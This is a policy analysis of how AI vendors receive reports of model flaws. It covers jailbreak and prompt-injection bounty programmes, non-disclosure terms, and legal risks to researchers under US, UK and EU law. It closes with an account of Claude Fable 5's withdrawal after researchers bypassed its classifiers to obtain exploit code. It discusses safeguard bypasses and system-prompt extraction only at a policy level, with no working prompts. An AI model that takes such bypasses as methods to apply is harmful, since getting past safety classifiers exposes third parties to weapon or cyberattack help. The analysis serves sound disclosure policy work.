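Piao and colleagues sort vendors into three postures. They class 46 as proactive because these companies tell researchers how to report at least some AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, actively encourage reports, and several of these nine publish testing guides or separate severity ratings. Another 29 of the 46 add AI products or flaw types to an ordinary security policy, usually just by listing them. The remaining eight don't accept AI flaws in their main programme but offer an unrewarded alternative, such as an email address or a button in the product.

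The largest group is the 115 silent vendors, which have a reporting channel but no policy on AI flaws. Silent vendors may still fix such flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy did not mention AI flaws. For 49 silent vendors, the platform that hosts the bounty has added AI categories to its submission form, so a researcher can select "prompt injection" without knowing whether the vendor wants the report.

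The other 103 vendors are restrictive. Of these, 96 have no channel and seven explicitly exclude AI flaws or AI products. The boundaries between the groups must be approximate, because the seven and the 46 proactive vendors add up to 53, more than the 48 whose policies mentioned AI.

These policies also change quickly. Piao and colleagues used archived copies to find 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025. The first was Tripadvisor's exclusion of attacks on its AI product. At least twenty companies made such changes in 2024. If a government surveys current practice before writing a rule, parts of the survey will probably be out of date by the time the rule takes effect.

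### Reported flaws and recorded harm

Piao and colleagues compared vendors' disclosure policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, to see whether vendors ask for reports of the problems that occur. They linked about 320 of the database's 1,130 incidents to vendors whose policies mentioned AI. Of these, 26% involved discrimination and toxic content, 25% failures and limitations of AI systems, 15% misinformation and 11% breaches of privacy. Disclosure policies, however, concentrate on attacks such as model extraction and prompt injection. OpenAI, for example, appeared in about a quarter of the misinformation cases, but its bounty policy put problems with the content of model responses strictly out of scope.

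Some of this mismatch arises because the database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists notice a chatbot that spreads false claims more readily than a stolen model or a leak that the vendor fixes quietly. Bounties are also meant to find weaknesses before they cause incidents, so a successful bounty should leave few incidents of the kinds it covers. These two effects probably don't explain the whole gap, though. Most vendors' policies give users nowhere to report that a model repeatedly gives false medical information, even though this flaw could hurt people.

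### Twelve reporting systems compared

Once a reporter has found a channel, she has to complete its form, and the forms have little in common. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems: four run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three by security bodies such as CERT/CC, and five by incident databases and other organisations. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine from AI developers and 14 academics. Security researchers among the experts used early versions of the FLARE-AI form to report flaws they had already found.

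The comparison revealed five problems that a better system would have to solve. One is that reporters can't find the reporting channels. Many of the AI researchers consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had them, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC or CISA. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Reporters also had trouble finding out whether they could stay anonymous or publish afterwards. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and nine allowed public disclosure.

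Some reporting systems accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and each classifies flaws and harms in its own way. OpenAI had two forms that could cover the same flaw. Reporters have to decide which category a flaw belongs in before they submit it, although the provider's staff know the categories much better.

The third problem is that forms collect different information and often miss what the provider needs. OpenAI's bounty form had seven fields, four of them required, while the form for MITRE's ATLAS project, which tracks attacks on AI, had 53, of which 15 were required. CISA's form required the most fields, 18 to 20. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model's version, how the reporter reached it (the provider's website, its programming interface or another company's product) and the reporter's location, because laws differ. Most forms had a field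 only for the model's name, or left the rest to free text. Recipients also considered it critical to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms had a field for this.

In the consultation, people who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted a full one. Longpre and colleagues designed a form with up to 30 fields, six of them required, that shows questions only where they apply. This seems a sensible compromise, though they have not yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster repairs.

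The fourth problem is sharing reports between organisations. Eight of the 12 systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but the systems had no common machine-readable format. FLARE-AI can send one report to several recipients.

The last problem, narrow but serious, concerns material that is illegal even to possess, above all sexual images of children. A researcher who shows that an image model produces such material could commit an offence by attaching the evidence to a report. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this in its reporting form.

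### Where a jailbreak report can go

A provider can have several reporting channels and still have none that fits a particular report. Jailbreaks are the clearest example, and the fullest account of the problem is Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several leading developers. They write partly from their own experience and want providers to change, so their account is best read alongside the providers' terms.

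Two of those programmes pay for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different harmful requests. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers those that make its models give detailed information about biological threats. In July, OpenAI (2026) made a similar bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward. It had opened a broader Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an unpaid Anthropic programme for jailbreaks that get one model, Claude Fable 5, to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic confirms that researchers can submit such jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounty programmes.

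| Programme | Who can take part | Jailbreaks accepted | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Approved applicants | Universal, biological threats | Non-disclosure agreement; up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | No non-disclosure agreement; no payment |
| OpenAI, biology | Approved applicants | Universal, biological threats | Non-disclosure agreement; $50,000 for a full success |
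| OpenAI, safety | Public programme | None as a rule | Rewards for other flaws, such as prompt injection |

A jailbreak that yields instructions for fraud does not clearly fit any of these programmes. OpenAI may make an exception in its safety bounty for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix, but it decides case by case. The same bounty accepts prompt injections that don't work every time, as long as they work at least half the time. OpenAI's staff can also move a report between the safety and security programmes, so the reporter doesn't have to choose the right one.

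According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. SpaceXAI directs reports of model problems to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. This is one case, and the company may have acted on the report without telling him, but he had no way to find out. A reporter in that position may reasonably decide to publish.

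Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to such silence, citing legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. But they have no direct evidence that this explains any particular company's conduct, and understaffing would produce the same silence. Better-connected people who report flaws do get answers. Gleave's organisation has contacts at the companies, and he says the companies listen but dispute how serious a flaw is, decide alone when to fix it, and don't promise to act.

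### Non-disclosure agreements

Approved applicants at Anthropic and OpenAI get a response, but they give up much of their freedom to discuss what they find. Participants in Anthropic's model safety bounty may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreak, including one the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar terms from OpenAI, which cover all prompts, model responses, findings and communications.

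Part of this secrecy is easy to defend. Anthropic gives participants free access to its latest protected model and a set of harmful biological questions to test it with. Publishing the questions could help an attacker and would spoil the test. There is much less reason to keep a jailbreak secret indefinitely after it is fixed, especially if the researcher describes only its general type. Embargoes in ordinary coordinated disclosure end, but Anthropic can choose to keep this one in place permanently.

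The agreements also make it harder for researchers to warn other companies. On a plain reading, a researcher who submits the three-provider bypass to Anthropic's model safety bounty needs Anthropic's consent to tell OpenAI and Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say such agreements leave the researcher's position legally ambiguous, and a cautious person would probably stay quiet. Anthropic's cyber programme, however, lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. This makes it hard to argue that a provider needs a blanket agreement to receive dangerous findings safely.

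Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for narrower agreements that cover full prompts and harmful outputs, allow general publication after a fix or a set period, and permit reports to governments and other affected companies. They also ask providers to publish their grading criteria, since Anthropic and OpenAI decide whether a submission deserves payment. Their request for year-round bounties, published in August 2026, seems partly out of date because both biological bounties were already continuous by then. The remaining restrictions limit who may join, which harms count and what participants may say.

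### Google's case against jailbreak bounties

Google has given the clearest argument for excluding jailbreaks from a bounty. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope because Google did not consider a reward programme the right format for content problems. Prompt injection was apparently not fully excluded, as Longpre and colleagues found that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack were in scope.

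Google says it excludes content problems from its bounty because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave). A bounty works best when one report leads to one repair, but a provider that blocks one wording of a jailbreak may soon receive another. Google also says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that complete mitigation may be infeasible (quoted by Piao and colleagues). Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly exclude answers to harmful questions if they are already available online.

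Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the claim about long-term effort because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The point about the user's own session is also less persuasive for dangerous requests, such as help with a weapon, because the possible victims are outside the session. OpenAI once made much the same argument as Google, that model problems are not standalone faults it can fix directly, yet it now pays for universal jailbreaks in biology. It avoids a flood of minor reports by limiting the bounty to one serious harm.

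Even if Google is right not to pay for jailbreaks, it could still give the people who find them a proper form and a reply. Google asks researchers to report jailbreaks through feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the tools and found that they could label a response as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it. They received no acknowledgement and could not track what happened next. The separate form for illegal content doesn't guarantee action either.

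### The UK principles for safeguard bypass programmes

British officials have been more receptive to bounties for jailbreaks. In September 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published advice on them, titled *From bugs to bypasses* on AISI's site. It covers Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes, which offer rewards, and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the agencies started from the NCSC's existing toolkit for software vulnerabilities. They added lessons from AISI's safeguard evaluations and from a public contest in attacking AI agents that AISI helped judge.

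The agencies advise developers to have mature processes for managing security and handling disclosures before opening such a programme, because they may otherwise mishandle reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* sets out three principles for the programme itself. The developer should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. It should carry out its own review and address the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing conversations.

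These principles are practical. A review beforehand might have caught the filter problem that the DEF CON judges found only during their trial. Tools for sharing a conversation would also supply the details that Longpre and colleagues found missing, if the shared copy records the model's version.

The agencies warned that sorting and managing reports could take considerable work, and that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer. They left several questions to further research, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, how open programmes should be, and how organisations could handle attacks that transfer between models. The advice helps a single provider run a good programme, but the researcher whose bypass works on three providers' models would still have to contact each company herself.

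If a government required only companies with mature processes to accept reports, it would exempt the companies with the worst processes. A better rule would require every GPAI provider to have a basic reporting channel, and make mature processes a precondition only for bounties, which attract many more reports.

### What a government could require

The NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* includes an example of a basic disclosure policy that a government could adapt. For AI flaws, the evidence from existing channels supports the following minimum:

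- Anyone can report through a page that is easy to find and linked from the provider's security.txt file. The reporter doesn't have to apply, pay for an account or sign a non-disclosure agreement. A provider can still reserve special access, test questions and large bounties for people it has approved.
- The channel accepts every kind of flaw, including jailbreaks and harmful or false output. The provider lists separately which flaws it pays for. If a report reaches the wrong team, staff forward it instead of asking the reporter to start again.
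- The form has a short required part: what happened, which model and version, how the reporter reached it, how to reproduce the behaviour and how often it occurs. Another field records whether the flaw is already public. Everything else, such as a proposed severity or a list of other affected models, is optional.
- Reporters can describe a method as well as flag a single response, and can send dangerous details securely.
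- Reporters can withhold their names. The provider gives each report an identifier through which an anonymous reporter can answer questions, since many reports will need follow-up.
- A warning appears before the upload step that some material is illegal to possess or send, with directions to the proper authority.
- The provider acknowledges each report within a stated time, later tells the reporter whether it accepted the flaw, and gives a reason if it did not.
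- The terms allow the reporter to tell other affected providers, a coordinator or a responsible government agency.

Most of these requirements already exist somewhere. Three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared take anonymous reports, and Anthropic's cyber programme accepts jailbreak reports from anyone without requiring a non-disclosure agreement. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of policies that mention AI commit the vendor to a response time, compared with 31% of other policies. These times vary from a fixed number of days to "as soon as possible", so a government that wants comparable response times across vendors would have to set a specific limit. Most companies should be able to acknowledge a report within a few working days, because doing so requires no judgement about the flaw.

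Accepting reports of every kind of flaw would be the most burdensome requirement, because investigating every complaint about an ordinary mistake would leave providers less time for dangerous flaws. The rule could let providers group duplicates, close reports that lack the required details, and handle single bad answers through ordinary product feedback. It could also start with providers above a certain size and require smaller vendors only to publish a contact address and a short policy, which is close to what Piao and colleagues recommend for companies with no channel.

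A regulator can easily check whether a provider has published an address for flaw reports, but an address doesn't show that anyone reads them. SpaceXAI had one when Barton-Cooper sent his report. A government could require providers to publish how many reports they receive, how long they take to reply and how many they accept. It could also send test reports. Both checks would cost much less than investigating individual complaints, and neither would reveal the flaws.

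## Legal protection for people who find and report flaws

A channel that accepts every kind of flaw will not help much if the people who use it lose their accounts or end up in court. For someone who tests a commercial chatbot through an ordinary account, the most likely penalty is a ban. Prosecution and copyright claims look much less likely, at least in the United States. But researchers there rely on a policy for prosecutors and an interpretation by the Copyright Office, neither of which binds courts.

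### Account bans and contract claims

AI providers' terms of service often prohibit users from bypassing safeguards. The researcher with the three-provider bypass may therefore break three contracts just by checking that it works. Each provider can close her account and could, in principle, sue her for breach of contract.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) gives two examples of AI companies suspending or banning the accounts of people who tested their systems. Researchers who tested jailbreaks on several chatbots left Baidu's Ernie out of their main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspension, and ran only a smaller test on it. The image generator company Midjourney twice banned Reid Southen after he reported results on what he and a co-author called its plagiarism problem. He opened two more accounts to finish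 the project, but Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees.

Both projects still produced results, which is one reason the Office was not persuaded that the research needed a copyright exemption. But the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, said a ban can extend to a person's email address, internet address and credit card. Academic researchers told the Office that the fear of losing an account is enough to deter people who need it for other work. They also said independent testing was concentrated on Meta's open models, which anyone can download and run without an account. If they are right, bans push outside testing away from the hosted models that most people use.

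### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

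A user who types a jailbreak into a chatbot she is allowed to use has probably not accessed anything without authorization. She takes a greater legal risk if she uses a prompt injection to make an assistant reveal another customer's email. Yet Piao and colleagues found that vendors are most eager to hear about flaws of this second kind.

Since May 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice has directed federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. According to *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, researchers qualify if they access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that type of device or service safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort a system's owners does not qualify. Breaking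 a website's terms of service is not in itself enough for federal charges. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the Act.

This test is sensible, but researchers can't depend on it. Krebs on Security reported that legal experts still advised caution, because the policy is not a defence in court and doesn't stop companies from suing. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* questions how much the policy changed federal practice. The Justice Department can rewrite the policy without Congress, and state prosecutors have their own computer crime laws. The department has archived the announcement with a general warning that the content may be outdated, but that doesn't mean it has withdrawn the policy.

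The policy is also a poor fit for some AI research. A researcher who shows that a model invents medical advice, or rates job applicants differently by race, may not be looking for a "security flaw or vulnerability." If she used an ordinary account, she probably hasn't broken the CFAA, but the policy gives her no extra assurance.

British and European law both rest on the idea of unauthorised access. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, and the Act as passed had no defence for research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right where the person breaches a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Whether a chatbot's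 refusal training counts as a security measure is unclear. Member states can add their own protections for researchers, so the legal risk of the same test could vary by country.

### Copyright law and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The existing exemption for good-faith security research requires either a lawfully acquired device or permission from the computer's owner or operator, so it does not cover someone testing a hosted chatbot against the provider's wishes.

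In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption covering research into bias in generative AI. The bug bounty company HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported the petition and asked for a wider exemption that would also cover discrimination, infringement and other harmful output. Opponents, including groups that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, replied that terms of service were blocking the research, and that the Office had no power to change a contract.

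The Register agreed with them on that point and recommended refusing the exemption. The Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Register's reasoning is still useful to researchers because she examined the methods they had described and found that section 1201 probably doesn't apply to any of them.

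- **Accounts.** Most district courts have held that logging in with valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the user has no permission to use them. The Register applied this to researchers who open a new account after a ban. Hacking the login system would be different.
- **Rate limits**, which cap how many requests a user can send. A user gets past a limit by waiting, so it doesn't control access to a work in the way a password does. The Register thought that switching internet addresses to avoid a limit probably wasn't circumvention either, but she had little evidence on it.
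- **Safeguards.** Filters, hidden instructions and safety training let through an almost unlimited variety of prompts, so they don't work like a lock. As far as the Register could tell, a system processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt.

She also thought the research would be fair use if it involved any copying that mattered, and worried that granting an exemption would imply that people without one were breaking the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* concludes that researchers threatened with a section 1201 suit over these methods may have grounds to call the threat baseless, but they do not have an exemption.

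The decision is also narrow. It concerns only hosted services, and the Register called parts of the supporting record thin. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that comments on proposed exemptions, agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits but not about every jailbreak. NTIA thinks a researcher circumvents a technological measure by using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model was trained to keep secret. Reporting a leaked system prompt is therefore somewhat riskier than reporting dangerous advice.

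The Register suggested that Congress might want to act, and invited researchers to return in the next round with better evidence. That round is now open, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office's notice of 28 October 2026 groups the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit evidence by 7 December and opponents by 22 February 2027. The Register intends to renew every current exemption except the one for medical device repair, which needs a full review, so the existing security research exemption should last until October 2030.

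Anyone seeking an AI exemption from section 1201 will find it hard to prove that one is needed. The 2024 petition failed partly because its supporters could not identify any project that the section had stopped. If the Register is right that the section doesn't apply, such projects will be hard to find, except where researchers were deterred because they mistakenly thought it did.

Publishing a testing tool is a separate problem because section 1201 also bans distributing circumvention tools, and the temporary exemptions don't lift that ban. GitHub, where many researchers publish code, received more circumvention claims in 2025 than in any earlier year it has reported on, mostly because of a few very large takedowns, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026).

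### What companies promise

Much of the legal risk to researchers comes from providers' own contracts, so providers can remove much of it themselves. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that they make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action over good-faith, public-interest research that follows established disclosure practice. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close researchers' accounts for that research. Researchers need both because a company that promises not to sue could still block their access. NIST's draft Practice 6.4 also combines the two.

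The proposal's most important condition is about who decides what good faith means. When the proposal appeared in 2024, Meta and Anthropic left that decision to their "sole discretion". A promise of protection on those terms helps researchers the company already likes, but it is weakest for those whose findings embarrass the company, who are the most likely to need it.

A company's promise not to sue binds only that company. Explicitly authorising the testing protects researchers more, because liability under the CFAA depends on authorisation and section 1201 covers acts done without the copyright owner's authority. A prosecutor would find it hard to argue that a researcher lacked authorisation when the provider had given it publicly in advance. But the company cannot authorise access to systems that belong to someone else, such as an email service connected to its assistant, and it cannot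 make promises for its competitors. A researcher who finds a bypass that works on three providers' systems therefore needs a promise from each provider.

Providers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories commit not to retaliate legally or technically against independent external evaluators for testing a model and publishing the results. Evaluators must follow the provider's disclosure procedure and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' confidential data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. These terms address several complaints about company promises, because they cover account bans and state the conditions in advance. But they were written for evaluators to whom providers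 give access, so ordinary customers who find a flaw can't rely on them.

### Testing with a model and testing the model

Some of the current debate about safe harbours concerns using AI models to test other systems, rather than testing the models themselves. For example, a security specialist may use a model to look for weaknesses in a hospital's network, with the hospital's permission. The hospital owns the network, and the AI company only supplies a tool. When a researcher tests the model itself, the AI company is the owner, and the researcher lacks its permission.

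Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None creates an offence for researchers or contains a safe harbour for authorised security work that uses an AI model. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, which in most of the bills include cyberattacks.

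Disclose.io is concerned that developers with a legal duty to reduce cyberattack risk will refuse more requests that look like hacking, including those from people with permission. The bills in California and several other states set a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no authorised test comes close to that. But developers have to restrict the capabilities that might cause such harm, and ordinary testers use the same capabilities. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and acknowledges that AI companies were refusing such requests before the bills were drafted. The inference is plausible, but the review doesn't show that any refusal resulted from a state law.

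State provisions differ in how they could apply to security testers. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, covers cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", without separating attackers from hired testers. California and the states that follow it cover only conduct without meaningful human oversight, which excludes a tester who directs each step but might include an automated scanner that she leaves running. Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation and that damages data or systems, so an authorised test is not a cyberattack. Disclose.io recommends this wording but notes that it only excludes authorised tests from the risk that developers must plan for. A developer can still treat such a test as misuse.

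Connecticut's wording would do little for someone who tests the model itself without the provider's authorisation, because a law that protects authorised testing doesn't protect them. A safe harbour for flaw research therefore has to state when people may test without individual permission. A legislature could put both protections in one law but would need to write them separately.

### Material that is illegal to possess

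Possessing the evidence of some flaws is a crime. A researcher who gets an image model to produce a sexual image of a child possesses that image before she reports it, and her good motive may be no defence. Longpre and colleagues call these strict-liability cases, though lawyers usually use that term for offences that need no proof of intent, and possession offences often do require knowledge.

US federal law has a narrow defence for someone who possessed fewer than three such images and, promptly and in good faith, destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement without letting anyone else see them. Someone who sent one to the AI provider would lose this defence. This conflicts with the usual advice to include the output in a flaw report, with enough detail for the provider to reproduce it. The defence covers possession but not production, so it may not help someone who prompted the model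 to make the image.

The child safety experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted warned that reporting forms could lead people to distribute illegal material by accident. A form can warn people not to upload the images and ask instead for the time of the request and a general written description. The provider can then search its own logs, though it also needs legal advice on what it may keep. People who come across the material by accident can report it this way, but deliberate testing needs a different solution.

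Authorising particular organisations to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse images is safer than a general safe harbour for researchers, which would give collectors of such images an excuse. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let approved bodies, such as AI developers and child-safety charities, run these tests. Requiring approval would prevent little useful research, since few outsiders have good reason to run the tests and a small number of specialists can cover the main models.

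### Three designs for a safe harbour

For other flaws, a government can let companies decide whether to offer protection, require them to offer it, or write a defence into law. Each option protects against different risks.

| Design | Who sets the conditions | Account bans | Lawsuits by the provider | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary company promise | The provider | Only if the provider includes them | Yes, within its terms | Only indirectly, if the promise authorises the testing |
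| Promise required by government | The government, as a minimum | Yes, if the rule includes them | Yes | Only indirectly, in the same way |
| Statutory defence | The legislature | No, unless the law adds a rule on accounts | Yes, if it covers civil claims | Yes |

The main objection to all these protections is that attackers will claim to be researchers. This concern is reasonable, but its importance depends on what the protection would let an attacker do.

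An attacker gains almost nothing from a provider's voluntary promise of legal protection, because the provider can exclude anyone it distrusts and suspend an account at once. But that freedom also makes the promise unreliable for honest researchers, and providers that don't want outside testing won't make one.

A required promise takes away some of that freedom, so the objection is stronger here, particularly for account suspensions. If providers could never suspend anyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would all claim to be researchers. The rule can instead let a provider suspend an account first, then require it to give a reason and hear an appeal within a set time, with an independent body deciding disputes. An attacker who won an appeal by deceit would gain little, because the restored account would still have its ordinary safeguards and the attacker could probably have opened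 a new account anyway, as Southen did twice.

Registering researchers in advance would help too, but vetting by employer or university would shut out independent researchers and anyone who finds a flaw by chance. Such vetting makes more sense as a condition for privileges, such as access to a model with fewer safeguards, than for protection from a lawsuit.

A statutory defence offers the most protection, so it should carry the strictest conditions. Belgium adopted one for security research in 2023. The researcher must have no intent to harm, do no more than is necessary to prove the flaw, and promptly notify both the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They may not publish without the centre's consent. These conditions exclude extortionists, who intend harm, and thieves who copy a customer database, which goes beyond proving the flaw. A court can check afterwards whether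 the researcher met the conditions. For AI flaws the evidence should be unusually good, since the provider's logs record what the researcher typed, how often, and whether they stopped once they had shown the problem. A deadline for reporting would also prevent attackers from using the defence if they claim to be researchers only after the police contact them.

For AI, limits on data access cover only part of the danger, because a researcher can obtain instructions for a weapon without accessing anyone's private data. The conditions for legal protection should therefore also require researchers to produce no more dangerous output than is needed to prove the flaw, store it securely, and send it only to people who have to repair or assess the flaw.

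In 2024, the Register also had reservations about an exemption for testing on other people's servers, because running AI models costs money and heavy testing could make free or cheap services harder to offer. A cap on the number of requests would address most of this concern. It is also a good reason to limit the defence to ordinary use of an account and require permission for large automated experiments.

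A statutory defence helps researchers only after someone has charged or sued them, and many would give up long before that. A required promise from AI providers takes effect earlier, and it also addresses account bans, which, on the 2024 evidence, obstruct research more than any statute does. If a government can adopt only one of these reforms, the required promise is probably the better choice. The promise should expressly authorise the testing it covers, apply to all flaws and not only security vulnerabilities, and allow researchers to warn other affected providers. A statutory defence is worth adding mainly for flaws that expose other people's data or systems, because no AI provider can authorise access to those.

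## Deciding which flaws are serious: severity scales and the Claude Fable 5 suspension

A provider that accepts reports of every kind of flaw still has to decide which ones matter. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million questions a day and gets one in a thousand wrong. Each of those 100,000 wrong answers arguably violates an implicit policy that answers should be true, which would make it a flaw under Longpre and colleagues' broad definition. No provider could investigate them all, and a government that asked for every report would struggle to find the dangerous ones.

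One threshold is probably not enough, because some decisions have much greater downsides than others. Logging a report has little downside, so evidence of a repeatable failure should suffice. Warning competitors or the government spreads sensitive information, so it should require evidence that the flaw could do serious harm. Forcing a company to withdraw a model should require the strongest evidence. In June 2026 the US government effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 over a safeguard bypass, although there was no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was.

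### How CVSS scores software flaws

Software companies mostly rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. An analyst answers fixed questions about how hard the attack is, such as whether it works over the internet, depends on unusual conditions, needs an account, or needs a user to click on something. Other questions cover damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10, where 9 or more is critical. Organisations can then adjust the score if attackers are already using the flaw or the affected system is especially important to them.

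If anyone on the internet could read every file in the file-sharing program from the first section without an account, but couldn't change or delete anything, version 3.1 of CVSS would rate the flaw 7.5, which is high. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon scores zero because it doesn't expose data, change data or interrupt a service. The formula returns zero whenever all three kinds of damage are absent, however easy the attack is.

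CVSS still works for AI flaws that lead to ordinary breaches, such as a prompt injection that leaks a customer's email. Kumari's *Explained* reports Microsoft's advice to judge an AI incident by consequences such as unauthorised access, not by the jailbreak technique. But CVSS lets an analyst record attack complexity only as low or high, which is crude for a prompt that works one time in twenty. The base score also ignores what attackers can already do by other means. That makes sense for a break-in, which harms the victim whatever other bugs exist, but less sense for a chatbot's answer, which adds little danger if a search engine gives the same one.

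Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when nobody can fully solve a security problem, organisations need a standard way to describe severity so they know what to deal with first. The software industry took two decades to learn this, but AI companies had much less time because the Fable 5 dispute began within days of the model's release.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

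Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too.

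Amazon researchers found a way past these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted the Trump administration. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. On a call on Friday 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the safeguards and argued that a specific bypass was less dangerous than a broad one.

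At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export-control directive. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that it came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

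On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again on 1 July with a new classifier.

#### The government's account

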